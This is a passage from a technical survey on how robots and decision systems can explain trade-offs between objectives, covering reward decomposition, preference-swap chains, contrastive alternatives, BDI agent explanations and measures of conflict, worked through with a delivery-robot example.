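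For C against D, the disadvantages add up to 2.7, and the advantage in time, 3.2, is enough to outweigh them. Without time the set of advantages is empty, so *v* is 0 and any single disadvantage exceeds it. Juozapaitis and colleagues prefer the larger one in such cases, which here is safety. The explanation is that C is quicker than D, and that this outweighs its being less safe. For A against B both lists are empty, so the user can see that B has no advantage over A.

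A single advantage may often be enough to explain a choice. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, an earlier paper from the same group, Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018) trained a program to collect fruit on a grid while avoiding lightning. They used nine reward types, one for the lightning and one for each place where fruit grew. At one point the program moved right. Compared with moving up, this had four disadvantages worth 0.20 in total, and the three largest advantages, worth 0.22, outweighed them. Compared with moving left, it had disadvantages worth about 0.12, and the advantage from a single fruit, worth 0.14, outweighed them. When Erwig and colleagues counted the advantages needed for every pair of actions, one was enough in the vast majority of cases. But eight of the nine reward types were for fruit and differed only in location, so a robot that trades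 speed against people's safety may need longer explanations.

### What the short explanation leaves out

The explanation of C against D gives the user the advantage that decided the choice and the largest disadvantage, but leaves out that C is also more intrusive and that the choice was close. If the robot displays only the two bars it kept, 3.2 and 2.4, C appears to lead by 0.8 instead of 0.5.

The error can be much larger. Suppose a route has one advantage worth 10 and ten disadvantages worth 0.99 each. The disadvantages add up to 9.9, so the single advantage is enough to outweigh them, and *v* is again 0. The method therefore keeps only one disadvantage, and the user sees 10 against 0.99, although the robot's margin was only 0.1. By definition, the method keeps only one disadvantage whenever one advantage is enough, as it was most of the time in the fruit experiment. The explanation can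 also make a clear choice look close. If C had another advantage worth 3.0, its margin would rise to 3.5, but the robot would still report only that time outweighed safety.

A stricter definition avoids overstating the lead. Khan, Poupart and Black proposed a minimal sufficient explanation in 2009 in which, as Juozapaitis and colleagues describe it, every reason left out counts as if it had its worst possible value. A listener then doesn't have to trust the system about the omissions. For C and D, however, the robot would have to give all three numbers, because on a scale from 0 to 10 an unmentioned difference in safety could be as bad as −4 and one in non-intrusion as bad as −2. Juozapaitis and colleagues chose the looser definition partly because it gives shorter explanations and because the system based its preference on the values it predicted, not on the worst case. A simple compromise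 would be to add the margin to the short explanation, as in "C is quicker, which outweighs its being less safe, and it leads by 0.5 points overall."

The result also depends on how the designer divides the reward. If the robot counted collisions with people and with furniture separately, and each accounted for half of C's disadvantage in safety, the explanation would keep only one of them. The user would then see 3.2 against 1.2, even though the routes and the robot's choice had not changed. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in another survey, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, note that the designer has to split the reward into meaningful terms before learning starts. Terms that are meaningful to an engineer may not be meaningful to anyone else. The spacecraft's reward, for example, had a term for contact between its legs and the ground.

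### Choosing what to mention by looking at the weights

Decision analysts, who help people compare options such as job offers or suppliers, worked on this problem before reinforcement learning researchers did. In 1994, Klein and Shortliffe proposed mentioning an objective only if its weighted difference is unusually large, by a chosen number of standard deviations. This shortens the list, but the choice of number is hard to justify.

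Labreuche (2011), in *A general framework for explaining the results of a multi-attribute preference model*, objected that earlier research had no formal justification for the arguments it selected. Labreuche's framework looks for changes in the weights that would reverse the choice and mentions the objectives whose weights have to change. Because choices range from trivial to very tight, it uses several kinds of reasoning:

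- If the chosen option is better on every objective, the explanation is simply that.
- If the other option would win under neutral weights, such as equal ones, the actual weights decided the matter. The explanation mentions important objectives on which the chosen option is better and unimportant ones on which it is worse.
- If exchanging weights between objectives would reverse the choice, the explanation points out that an objective on which the chosen option is better matters more than one on which it is worse.
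- In the remaining cases, the explanation is that the advantages are much larger than the disadvantages.

With equal weights, C would still beat D, by about 5.67 to 5.5, so the robot's weights are not what put C ahead. Swapping the weights on time and safety changes nothing because both are 0.4. Swapping the weights on time and non-intrusion gives C 4.8 and D 6.2, which reverses the choice. By this reasoning, the robot should explain that time, on which C is better, matters more than non-intrusion, on which C is worse.

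The minimal sufficient explanation mentioned safety instead. Both explanations are correct, but safety is where C lost most of its points, while the low weight on non-intrusion is a priority that the user could dispute. An explanation that left out safety would poorly serve someone worried about collisions. The comparison of weights also depends on the scales, so a designer who rescales non-intrusion can make it look less important without changing any trade-off.

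In later work, *Justifying Dominating Options when Preferential Information is Incomplete*, Labreuche, Maudet and Ouerdane (2012) let the length of the explanation depend on how close the choice is. In their model, an option beats another if the criteria in its favour carry more than half of the total weight, however large or small the differences are. (Under this rule D would beat C, since safety and non-intrusion together have a weight of 0.6.) They consider a specific explanation unnecessary if every criterion favours the winner, or if the weight in its favour is above a threshold that the designer sets. They give more detail when the majority is narrow. A robot that uses a weighted sum could likewise show all its bars when the reasons on both sides nearly balance. The minimal sufficient explanation, by contrast, can be just as short for a narrow win as for a clear one.

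They also deal with a user who has never stated exact weights, only comparisons between groups of criteria, and they grade explanations by how hard it is to derive the conclusion from these comparisons. Suppose the user has said that criterion 4 is more important than criteria 2 and 3 together. It obviously follows that 4 is more important than 3. Suppose the user has also said that 1 and 3 together outweigh 2 and 4, and that 2 and 3 together outweigh 1. It then follows that 3 and 4 together outweigh 1 and 2, but few users would see this unaided, because the proof requires adding the comparison of 1 and 3 with 2 and 4 to twice each of the others.

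### Chains of preference swaps

Telling a user that time contributed 3.2 points may not help if the points mean nothing to them. In *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps*, Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues (2015) justify choices without mentioning points or weights, by breaking one difficult comparison into a chain of easy ones. In the simplest preference swap, two options differ on only two objectives, each is better on one of them, and the person prefers the first option.

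For the delivery robot, the chain needs an imaginary route that scores 3 for time, 9 for safety and 4 for non-intrusion:

1. C (10, 3, 4) is better than the imaginary route (3, 9, 4), because seven points for time are worth more than six for safety.
2. The imaginary route (3, 9, 4) is better than D (2, 9, 5.5), because one point for time is worth more than one and a half for non-intrusion.

Anyone who accepts both steps and has transitive preferences must accept that C is better than D. The overall scores fall from 6.0 to 5.6 to 5.5 along the chain, but the user doesn't need to know them. A user who rejects step 1 learns exactly where their preferences differ from the robot's scoring.

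The idea comes from even swaps, an older procedure by Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa. It changes an option on one objective and compensates on another, so that the person likes the new option exactly as much as the old one. It repeats this until one option dominates the other. Belahcene and colleagues also want to explain choices to people who have stated only a few preferences, which are almost never enough to establish that two options are exactly equal. They therefore allow each option in the chain to be worse than the one before it, and require each step to hold under every set of value functions that fits the stated preferences.

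Their example is a choice between two offices. One is 45 minutes away, has no gym, measures 450 square metres and costs €5,000. The other is 15 minutes away, has a gym, measures 180 square metres and costs €12,500. The person has already compared a few imaginary offices, and two of the answers were:

- An office 50 minutes away with no gym, 200 square metres and a cost of €5,000 is better than one at the same distance with a gym, 400 square metres and a cost of €12,000.
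- The €12,000 office just described is better than one 15 minutes away with no gym, 200 square metres and the same cost.

The cheapest of these offices is therefore better than the nearest one. As they differ only in commute and cost, paying €5,000 instead of €12,000 must matter more to this person than commuting 15 minutes instead of 50. A third answer helps show, in a similar way, that having 400 square metres instead of 200 matters more than having a gym. The chain for the real offices has two steps, each based on the person's answers. It first goes from the cheap office to an imaginary one that is 15 minutes away and costs €12,500 but is otherwise the same. This is worse because the person cares more about cost than about commuting. The chain then goes to the expensive office, which is worse still because the person cares more about space than about the gym.

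A chain is only convincing if it is short, however simple its steps are, and Belahcene and colleagues prove that some choices have no short chain. With just three objectives, and no restriction on how many levels of each objective the person's statements refer to, they can construct a case that needs at least 2*p* steps for any number *p*. Their construction alternates between two kinds of small swap, one point on objective 1 against one point on objective 2, then one point on objective 1 against one point on objective 3.

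The chain has a maximum length if the person's statements refer to only two levels of each objective, as in the office example. Belahcene and colleagues call such two-level scales "binary reference scales". The explanation must then pair each disadvantage with a different advantage that outweighs it. With *n* objectives there can be at most *n*/2 such pairs, and the chain may need one more step at each end to get from the real options to the reference levels and back. A choice that can be explained this way therefore needs at most *n*/2 + 2 steps, with *n*/2 rounded down, which is four for the offices and seven for a choice with ten objectives.

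Some choices have no such chain. The same person's answers imply that they would take a near, large and expensive office with a gym over a far, small and cheap one without. But their answers do not establish that any one of those advantages outweighs the extra cost, so the cost cannot be paired with any of them. Belahcene and colleagues show that, on binary scales, every implied choice has a chain if each of the person's original statements trades just one objective against one other.

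Larger steps, which compare more than two criteria at a time, can explain more choices. Ouerdane (2026), in *Shedding Light on Explainability of Decisions Stemming from Additive Decision Models*, gives the example of two candidates with grades in seven medical subjects. After weighting, the winner is ahead by 126 in biology, 40 in forensic pathology and 36 in genetics, and behind by 70 in chemistry, 60 in diagnosis and 54 in epidemiology. Pairing single subjects fails because only biology is large enough to outweigh any of the disadvantages. But biology outweighs diagnosis and epidemiology together (126 against 114), and forensic pathology and genetics together outweigh chemistry (76 against 70). A minimal sufficient explanation would still need all six differences. The disadvantages add up to 184, so all three advantages are needed to outweigh them, and showing that all three are needed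 requires citing every disadvantage. The listener would have to compare three subjects with three others at once.

These larger steps are harder for people to judge and for computers to find. Deciding whether such an explanation exists is NP-complete, so researchers do not expect to find a method that is fast in every case. In practice, standard optimisation methods worked well for Ouerdane and colleagues. When they allowed one advantage to outweigh several disadvantages, and several advantages to outweigh one disadvantage, they could explain more than 90 percent of comparisons in artificial data. They could explain more than 99 percent of comparisons for a model that predicts from cell samples whether a tumour is malignant.

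When a person hasn't said enough to support every step, Ouerdane's group also builds chains whose steps are only compatible with what the person said. When recommending a hotel, for example, the system might tell a guest that "you might prefer" being close to the city over having breakfast. If the guest doesn't, the explanation fails, but the system has learned something about the guest. This fits Ouerdane's view that preferences have no ground truth and that people partly form them through discussion.

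### Objectives that interact

Both the bars and the swaps assume that each objective contributes to the score independently of the others. Belahcene and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on this separability.

Splitting a score into a contribution from each factor easily fails when the factors interact. Suppose a robot loses 6 points if it drives fast close to people, but none if it only drives fast or only passes close to people. One cannot say how many of the 6 points are due to speed. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes. In this example, the first factor added changes nothing and the second accounts for all 6 points, so each factor averages 3. Labreuche and Fossier (2018), in *Explaining Multi-Criteria Decision Aiding Models with an Extended Shapley Value*, extend the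 formula to models that group their criteria in a tree, and prove that only one measure of influence satisfies the conditions they consider desirable.

The resulting numbers still add up to the score, but they no longer mean what a listener would expect. An owner who sees a bar of −3 for speed would think that slowing down would gain 3 points, when it would gain all 6. Treating "driving fast near people" as a separate objective would be clearer for a robot like this.

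## Comparing the choice with rejected alternatives

Advocates of contrastive explanation think people understand a trade-off by seeing what the system gave up. The robot would describe another route it could have taken, in terms of minutes and collisions, and explain why it rejected that route, instead of listing points for and against route C. This also suits the way people ask questions, since "Why did you go that way?" usually means "Why that way and not another?", even if the person doesn't mention an alternative.

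### Describing plans in familiar terms

Sukkerd and colleagues turned this idea into a method for planners that minimise a weighted sum of costs. Such a planner needs only one number for the cost of each step, but a robot that stored only this number could not explain what it stood for. They therefore ask the designer to label the relevant features of each location and move, specify which features affect which objective, and give each objective a name that users will recognise. The robot can then draw its plan on a map that shows these features and report the expected result for each objective.

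The robot next checks whether another plan would do better on any objective. If no plan would be less intrusive, for example, it reports that its route is the least intrusive. If another plan would be less intrusive, the objectives conflict, and the robot needs an alternative to compare with its choice.

### Searching for an alternative

Suppose a fourth building has five equally intrusive routes, and the robot weights one expected collision the same as 18 minutes of travel. The user does not know this figure. The robot takes route G because that route has the lowest weighted total.

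| Route | Travel time (minutes) | Expected collisions | Total cost (time + 18 × collisions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| G (chosen) | 15 | 0.2 | 18.6 |
| H | 14.8 | 0.2125 | 18.625 |
| J | 10 | 0.6 | 20.8 |
| K | 9 | 2.2 | 48.6 |
| L | 17 | 0.1 | 18.8 |

Sukkerd and colleagues' method runs one search for each objective. To find a quicker route, it subtracts a required improvement, δ, from the travel time of the chosen route to get a target, θ. If δ is 3 minutes, θ is 12 minutes. The planner then solves the original problem again, but with travel time capped at θ and the weight on time reduced to a small positive number. Because the cap already ensures a quick route, the planner mainly minimizes losses on the other objectives. J and K both meet the target, and J causes fewer collisions, so the search returns J. A similar search for a route with at least 0.1 fewer collisions returns L.

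The alternative is always Pareto-optimal. Any plan that dominated it would also meet the limit and have a lower cost, so the planner would have picked that plan instead. The robot therefore can't make its choice look better by comparing it with a route that is worse in every way.

The search can also find compromises that a weighted sum would never select, such as the route that scored (4, 4) on speed and safety when the other two scored (10, 0) and (0, 10). If the robot has chosen the safest route, (0, 10), and looks for one that scores at least 3 on speed, it finds (4, 4), because the only other route that is fast enough, (10, 0), scores 0 on safety.

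When a limit is added to an MDP, linear programming, the standard way of solving the problem, can produce a policy that chooses at random. A robot that took J on 60 percent of trips and G on the other 40 percent would average exactly 12 minutes and 0.44 collisions. That meets the target with fewer collisions than J alone, so the standard method would rank such a mixture above J. But no single delivery would take 12 minutes, because each would take either J's time or G's. Sukkerd and colleagues rule out random policies because they are harder to describe and because the robot makes a trip like this only once.

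To rule them out, they use a formulation with two kinds of variable. The variable x(s, a) is the expected number of times the robot takes action *a* in state *s*, and Δ(s, a) is a switch that is either 0 or 1. The planner minimises the total cost of all the actions, subject to the limit on travel time and to these conditions:

x(s, a) ≤ X × Δ(s, a)

Σₐ Δ(s, a) ≤ 1

X is a constant at least as large as any x(s, a). An action whose switch is 0 can never occur, and each state can have at most one switch set to 1, so the robot always does the same thing in the same state. Further conditions make the robot leave each state as often as it enters it, except at the start and the goal. Linear problems with on/off variables are called mixed-integer linear programs, and they generally take longer to solve than ordinary linear programs.

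### How large an improvement to require

The designer's choice of δ determines which route the user hears about. If δ is one second, the search returns H, and the robot would explain that it could have saved 12 seconds by accepting 0.0125 more expected collisions. This is true, but few people could judge from it whether the robot decided well, and they would not learn that the trip could have taken 10 minutes instead of 15. Sukkerd and colleagues warn that comparing plans with very similar consequences may not help users understand the trade-off.

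Setting δ too high causes other problems. If δ is 6 minutes, the search returns K, which has eleven times as many expected collisions as G. If δ is 7 minutes, the search finds nothing, and the robot might wrongly report that G is already the quickest route.

Sukkerd and colleagues therefore suggest a soft constraint. The alternative must still be quicker than the chosen route, but it may miss the target, with a penalty that grows with the shortfall. With a target of 9 minutes, J misses by one minute. The planner picks J over K if the penalty for that minute is smaller than the cost of K's 1.6 additional collisions. But if the penalty is too small, the planner picks H again. A penalty that grows faster than the shortfall, such as its square, penalizes large misses like H's especially heavily. Sukkerd and colleagues give no general rule for setting the target or the penalty, which depend on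 the application, but they mention that the target could come from a user's question.

### What the robot tells the user

The robot states the result by filling in a sentence template. It would explain that J would shorten the trip from 15 to 10 minutes but raise the expected number of collisions from 0.2 to 0.6, and that it rejected J because the time saved is not worth the additional collisions. It would then compare G with L in the same way. The robot makes at most one comparison for each objective, so the explanation stays short even in a building with two hundred routes. In an experiment, people who received these comparisons were better at judging whether a robot's plan suited a given set of priorities.

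Each of these comparisons covers a whole trip, but Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) compare single moves in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*. Their method picks out critical states, where the best and worst available actions lead to very different results. On one square of their example map, a robot that moves east can expect to travel about 5.7 squares to its destination, while one that moves south can expect to travel about 9.7. The robot explains that it moves east because this leads to the shortest route. It may add that moving east leaves it more options later.

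These are good reasons to move east, but the explanation mentions no disadvantages. Chen and colleagues point out that a robot may have to balance distance against the risk of hitting pedestrians or cyclists. If the shortest route were also the riskiest, "it leads to the shortest route" would conceal the risk, which a pedestrian would want to know about.

### What a rejection reveals about the weights

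When the robot reports that five minutes were not worth 0.4 collisions, it also reveals something about its weights. Let *t* be the weight on one minute and *c* the weight on one expected collision. The robot rejected J, so J's additional collisions must have cost at least as much as the time it would have saved:

0.4 × c ≥ 5 × t

c / t ≥ 12.5

If everything else is equal, the robot's choice therefore implies that avoiding one expected collision is worth at least 12.5 minutes. L would have avoided 0.1 expected collisions but taken two minutes longer, and the robot rejected it, so avoiding one collision is worth at most 20 minutes. From two sentences, the user can work out that the figure, which is actually 18 minutes, lies between 12.5 and 20. A user who would wait half an hour to avoid a collision can then tell that the robot is less cautious than they are.

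Sukkerd and colleagues' searches produce such pairs when two objectives conflict, because one search improves the first objective at the expense of the second and the other does the reverse.

A rejected alternative shows how a system weighs two objectives against each other only if everything else is equal. *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) gives the example of a robot that plans a somewhat intrusive 5-minute trip with 0.2 expected collisions, rejecting a very intrusive 4-minute trip with 0.4 expected collisions. If intrusion did not matter, this would show that avoiding a collision is worth at least 5 minutes to the robot. But the robot might care very little about collisions and have rejected the quicker trip almost entirely because of the intrusion. With three objectives, one rejection limits only a combination of their weights, so the user needs more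 comparisons to separate them.

Each possible set of weights is a point in a space, and each rejected plan divides that space with a flat boundary. The weights on one side would have made the robot take the rejected plan, so the user can rule them out. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes the same geometry for robots that learn from people. When a person prefers one of two movements, the robot discards all the reward functions that would rank them the other way.

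Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use such cuts to teach people a robot's priorities through demonstrations. Their delivery robot treats crossing mud as equivalent to three additional moves. It first makes a detour of two additional moves around some mud, which shows that crossing is at least as bad as two moves. It then drives through mud where a detour would take four additional moves, which shows that crossing is no worse than four.

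The robot could simply tell people the figure. Lee and colleagues argue that people can find it hard to predict what a robot will do from a list of weights, particularly if there are many objectives or if some, such as the aggressiveness of a car's driving, are hard to define. Still, the figure and the comparison complement each other. Sukkerd and colleagues' method also lets the robot report how much each objective contributes to the total cost, from which a user could calculate the exact rate, but their sample explanations leave out these contributions. If the robot compared G with J and added that it counts a collision as 18 minutes, the user wouldn't have to do the arithmetic.

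Without the exact rate, the verdict doesn't show how clear the decision was. G would be better than J by the equivalent of 12 seconds if the robot counted a collision as 13 minutes, and by more than six hours if it counted a collision as 1,000 minutes. In both cases the robot would report that the time saved was not worth the additional collisions.

The inference also assumes that the robot trades minutes against collisions at a fixed rate. A robot with a hard limit of 0.5 expected collisions per trip would reject J however much time it saved, so a rate calculated from that rejection would not describe how the robot chose.

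The comparison with H narrows the range of possible weights more than the comparison with J does, even though it had seemed useless. H would have saved 0.2 minutes but added 0.0125 collisions, so its rejection shows that the robot counts a collision as at least as bad as 16 minutes of delay. Close alternatives often give tighter limits because, on many Pareto fronts, the first few minutes saved add the fewest collisions per minute, and the fewer collisions a rejected saving would have added per minute, the more weight the robot must give to each one. But this only works if the robot can estimate collisions to within a fraction of a hundredth. A program could use such comparisons to work out the weights, while a person is probably better off hearing about J.

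### Agents that explain themselves with beliefs and desires

Some agents have no weights for a user to infer. One example is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, which has beliefs about the world, goals (its desires) and plans it has committed to (its intentions). Its designer arranges the plans in a tree, where some goals branch into steps the agent has to complete and others branch into options from which it picks one. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) extends an earlier method for explaining such agents so that it can answer questions of the form "why did you do X instead of F?", where F is called the foil.

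The method draws on research by the psychologist Bertram Malle, who found that people explain their own choices with beliefs, desires and "valuings", which express a positive or negative attitude to an action or its outcome. A BDI agent's tree supplies all three. The desires are the goals above the action in the tree. The beliefs are the conditions that made the action possible or ruled out other options. The valuings are the agent's preferences for the option it took over others that were available.

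Winikoff's example is an agent that wants coffee. It can get bad coffee free from a kitchen, for which it needs a staff card, either its own or a colleague's. It can get better coffee from a machine in Ann's office if she is there, or pay for good coffee at a shop. Suppose Ann is out, the agent has money and both cards are available. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. If someone asks why it fetched its own card, the full explanation has six factors:

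- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred using its own card to using a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the person instead asks why the agent fetched its own card and not a colleague's, the explanation keeps only two factors: the agent had its own card and preferred using it. The method leaves out the reasons for wanting kitchen coffee because the foil, fetching a colleague's card, would also have led to kitchen coffee. It also leaves out the conditions for earlier actions, on the assumption that the person would have asked about those actions if they had been surprising.

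To find out how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes and up to five levels, using settings that imitated the tree of a pancake-making robot from earlier research. For every action in every tree, a program compared the number of factors in the full explanation with the number in the contrastive explanation for each possible foil. Because the method works by filtering, the contrastive explanations could not be longer. Once full explanations had more than about ten factors, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly the same, so the reduction grew with the length of the full explanation. Explanations also became much shorter for two trees from a programming competition, one for controlling a lift and one for logistics. The tests did not measure whether the remaining factors were what a person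 wanted to know.

A valuing conveys much less about a trade-off than Sukkerd and colleagues' comparison does. By default, it includes only which option the agent preferred, not how strongly. A user who hears that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee can't tell whether price, distance or something else decided it, or whether slightly cheaper shop coffee would have changed the decision.

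Designers can add some of this information by labelling each option with its quality, cost and distance, as in *Why Bad Coffee?*, an earlier paper by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues. The agent can then explain that although quality was its most important criterion, it chose the kitchen coffee because it was cheaper and closer than the shop's. This gives reasons for and against the choice, but not how large a saving would make up for a given loss of quality. For some agents no saving would be enough, as in one version of the example where the preference for real coffee over a "coffee-like substance" overrides everything else.

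In a survey reported in Winikoff and Sidorenko's *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, participants were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included valuings.

Other questions about BDI agents can be answered without referring to preferences. In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari describe a household robot that orders beer online and a user who asks why it didn't fetch one from the fridge. Their method finds a plan that would have included fetching a beer and looks for conditions that this plan required but the actual plan did not. It then searches the robot's log for the last event that made such a condition false. In this case, that event was the robot finding no beer in the fridge. The explanation identifies when the alternative became impossible, which is useful for finding faults. But users can't learn the robot's priorities from it, because the fridge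 would have been empty whatever those priorities were.

### Which alternative to compare with

An explanation of this kind is only as informative as the alternative it uses. If the delivery robot compared G only with K, the user would hear that it could have saved six minutes but would have had two more collisions. Almost everyone would agree with the robot, because rejecting K shows only that it considers a collision at least as bad as three extra minutes. But a user who considered a collision as bad as ten extra minutes would prefer J to G, and an explanation that never mentioned J would leave them satisfied with the wrong route, even though every statement in it was true. K is Pareto-optimal, so Sukkerd and colleagues' requirement does not exclude it, and a designer who wanted the robot to look good could get K by setting δ to six minutes.

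An alternative can also be fair but irrelevant to what the person wanted to know. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) gives the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly said he robbed banks "because that's where the money is". His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the person asking presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything.

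To find out how people work out the unspoken alternative, Besch and Gerstenberg had 200 participants read 15 short stories. In one, Sally opens a window in a hot room, although turning on the air conditioning would have worked better. One group chose which alternative someone had in mind when asking why she did it, while the other groups judged the alternatives in different ways. The first group's choices correlated most strongly, at 0.82, with what others thought could have happened instead. The correlation was 0.62 with judgements of which alternative was closest to what happened, and 0.58 with what people had expected before they knew the outcome.

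Similarity is therefore an imperfect guide. If several plans contain the foil, Davies and Esfandiari's method picks the one with conditions most like the actual plan's, which may not be the one the user is thinking of. Language models may not be reliable either. Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four models, all since superseded, and each model's most frequent choice matched people's most common choice in 5 to 12 of the 15 stories. GPT-5.2 matched it in 10.

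Winikoff encountered this problem with the pancake robot, which flipped a pancake with a spatula and explained that it had a spatula. This explains why it did not flip the pancake by throwing it, but omits that the first side was ready. In an experiment, participants preferred the full explanation in this case, and Winikoff suspects that throwing the pancake was not the alternative they had in mind.

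When a user doesn't name a foil, Winikoff's method includes every factor that would be relevant to any possible foil. This avoids guessing which one the user has in mind but loses much of the brevity. For example, if a user asks the coffee agent only why it fetched its own card, the explanation includes all six factors.

Users can avoid the guesswork by naming the alternative themselves, as Winikoff recommends. Garlan presented an extension of the delivery robot's method, then still in development, that turns a question such as "why not wait until someone moves the obstacle?" into a constraint. The planner finds a plan that satisfies the constraint, and the robot explains what this plan would gain and lose. The user can then refine the question and ask again. Even an alternative that is worse in every way can be useful to ask about, because learning that it is slower, riskier and more intrusive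 corrects the user's misunderstanding. A robot that volunteers only Pareto-optimal alternatives would never mention it.

But people can only ask about alternatives they can think of. Someone who has never seen the floor plan won't ask about J, so the robot still has to suggest some alternatives itself. Lee and colleagues choose what to show by modelling what the person currently believes. Their program tracks the weights the person might still consider possible, samples some, and works out what a robot with each set of weights would do. It then picks the demonstration that would rule out the most possibilities. In a user study, this made people better at predicting the robot's behaviour in difficult cases but worse in easy ones.

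## Reporting how strongly the objectives conflict

Two routes can tie because they barely differ or because large differences cancel out. Suppose a robot compares routes on time, safety and non-intrusion, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. In one building, the first route differs from the second by (0.1, −0.1, 0), so it is very slightly quicker and very slightly less safe. In another building, the differences are (8, −8, 0), so the first route is much quicker and much less safe. The margin is 0 in both buildings, and the robot could settle either choice by tossing a coin. Nobody would mind in the first building, where the tie is a case of indifference, but people who work in the second might object, because there the tie is a case of conflict between time and safety.

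A full bar chart would distinguish the two, since its bars would be 0.04 points long in the first building and 3.2 in the second. But someone who oversees a fleet of robots can't study a chart for every choice. If the robots also measured the conflict, they could pick out the choices with strong reasons on both sides, including those where one option still came out ahead, such as C over D.

### Separate totals for each side

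Flanigan and Si's model, which adds up the evidence for each option separately, gives each of a person's priorities a weight ωⱼ. If Δⱼ is how much better the first option is than the second according to priority *j*, the two totals are:

s⁺ = Σ ωⱼ × max(Δⱼ, 0)

s⁻ = Σ ωⱼ × max(−Δⱼ, 0)

Two thresholds, applied to the sum of these totals, r, and their difference, κ, determine the person's state of mind:

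- If r is below the first threshold, τᵣ, the person is indifferent.
- If r reaches τᵣ but the size of κ is less than τₖ × r, where τₖ is the second threshold, the person is in conflict.
- Otherwise the person prefers the option with more evidence in its favour.

Differences in this model are at most 1, so the robot's scores have to be divided by 10. Flanigan and Si set both thresholds to 0.25 in one of their simulations. With those values, the small tie has an r of 0.008 and counts as indifference, while the large tie has an r of 0.64 and a κ of 0 and counts as a conflict. C against D is also a conflict, because its r is 0.59 and its κ is 0.05, well below the 0.15 needed for a clear preference.

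A is better than B on every objective, but r is only 0.05, so the model oddly classifies the person as indifferent between them. A half-point difference on each objective may be too small to care about, or the threshold may be too high for these scales. The thresholds describe a particular person, and a designer using them in a robot would have to estimate them from people's answers.

Most systems that learn from human choices use a simpler model, which gives each option a single score, V. In the common Bradley-Terry version, the probability that someone chooses *y* over *z* is

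1 / (1 + exp(−β × (V(y) − V(z))))

where β sets how reliably people choose the option with the higher score. Flanigan and Si prove that score-based models like this one are a special case of theirs, with two restrictions. One is that both thresholds are zero, so indifference and conflict cannot occur. The main step in the proof shows that the difference between two scores equals s⁺ − s⁻. Since the probability depends only on this difference, the total amount of evidence drops out, and the model predicts a 50 percent chance for the small tie and the large tie alike.

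The other restriction is that how well an option satisfies a priority in one case can't depend on what happens in other cases. Suppose the people in an office want the robot to divide its disturbance fairly between two corridors. Which corridor it should use today depends on which it used yesterday, so asking them to compare two routes for a single trip may not reveal this wish. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of such comparisons can detect a priority in the extreme case where, depending on what happens elsewhere, it favours each answer equally often and equally strongly. A measure of conflict that considers one trip at a time would also miss such a priority.

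### When people have to pick a side

Flanigan and Si found some evidence that people often struggle with forced choices. They reviewed 20 interviews from an earlier study, in which each person made three decisions about which of two patients should get a kidney. Eighteen of the 20 people showed at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or mentioning how difficult the choice was, and eight did so in at least two of their three decisions.

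Flanigan and Si tested how forced answers affect a program that learns from them. They simulated people with known weights on five features of a candidate. The program assumed the standard score-based model and repeatedly asked which of two candidates should be selected, choosing its questions to be as informative as possible. Simulated people who were indifferent or in conflict either tossed a coin, followed their most important priority that gave a clear answer, or picked the candidate most like themselves.

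The program's estimates of the weights were off by 14 to 24 percent of the largest possible error, on average over 40 sets of true weights. Its decisions were much less affected, typically losing between 0.5 and 2.6 percent of the difference in value between the best and worst candidates. In the worst case that Flanigan and Si could construct, the loss was 17 to 39 percent. Favouring similar candidates did the most damage by both measures.

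In a second set of simulations, the simulated people could say they were undecided. With both thresholds at 0.4, the total error in the weights, which can be at most 2, fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and reached 0.014 after 100. A program that received only forced answers had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though the simulated people answered exactly as its model assumed. A program that discarded the undecided answers had an error of 0.34. Forced answers were better only when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about most questions.

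These results support letting people say that they can't decide, but they give little support to asking why. The program learned almost equally fast whether people distinguished conflict from indifference or reported both as indecision. Flanigan and Si still value the distinction because indifference shows where a decision rule can be flexible, which helps when several people have to agree on it, and conflict shows where the moral difficulties are. They also acknowledge that real people might claim to be undecided to avoid the effort of thinking, and that the gains could be smaller if the program did not choose its own questions.

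### Measuring the conflict in one choice

Several measures can express the conflict between two routes as a number. The simplest is the total for the weaker side divided by the total for the stronger side. For C against D, this gives 2.7/3.2, or about 0.84, on a scale from 0 (no opposition) to 1 (exact balance). This ratio is only an illustration, but it ranks choices in the same order as κ relative to r in Flanigan and Si's model, and as Opoku and Banahene's measure of conflict.

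Another approach is to calculate how far the weights would have to change to reverse the choice. If non-intrusion keeps its weight of 0.2 and safety gains whatever time loses, D overtakes C once the weight on time falls from 0.40 to below about 0.364. Corrente, Figueira and Greco (2013) describe several such methods in *The SMAA-PROMETHEE methods*. Some calculate the range within which each weight can vary without changing the ranking. Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis (SMAA) considers all the weights compatible with a person's stated preferences and calculates how often each result occurs. If the person has stated no preferences and every combination of weights is equally likely, C beats D in about 48 percent of cases.

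| Measure | A against B | C against D | Small tie | Large tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total for the first route | 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.04 | 3.2 |
| Total for the second route | 0 | 2.7 | 0.04 | 3.2 |
| Weaker total / stronger total | 0 | 0.84 | 1 | 1 |
| Shift of weight from time to safety that reverses or breaks the tie | none | 0.036 | any | any |
| Share of all possible weights that favour the first route | 100% | 48% | 50% | 50% |

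All three measures distinguish the comparison of A with B from that of C with D, even though the margins are equal. But they depend only on the balance between the two sides, so they can't distinguish the small tie from the large one. A robot would therefore also need to report the totals, or at least their sum.

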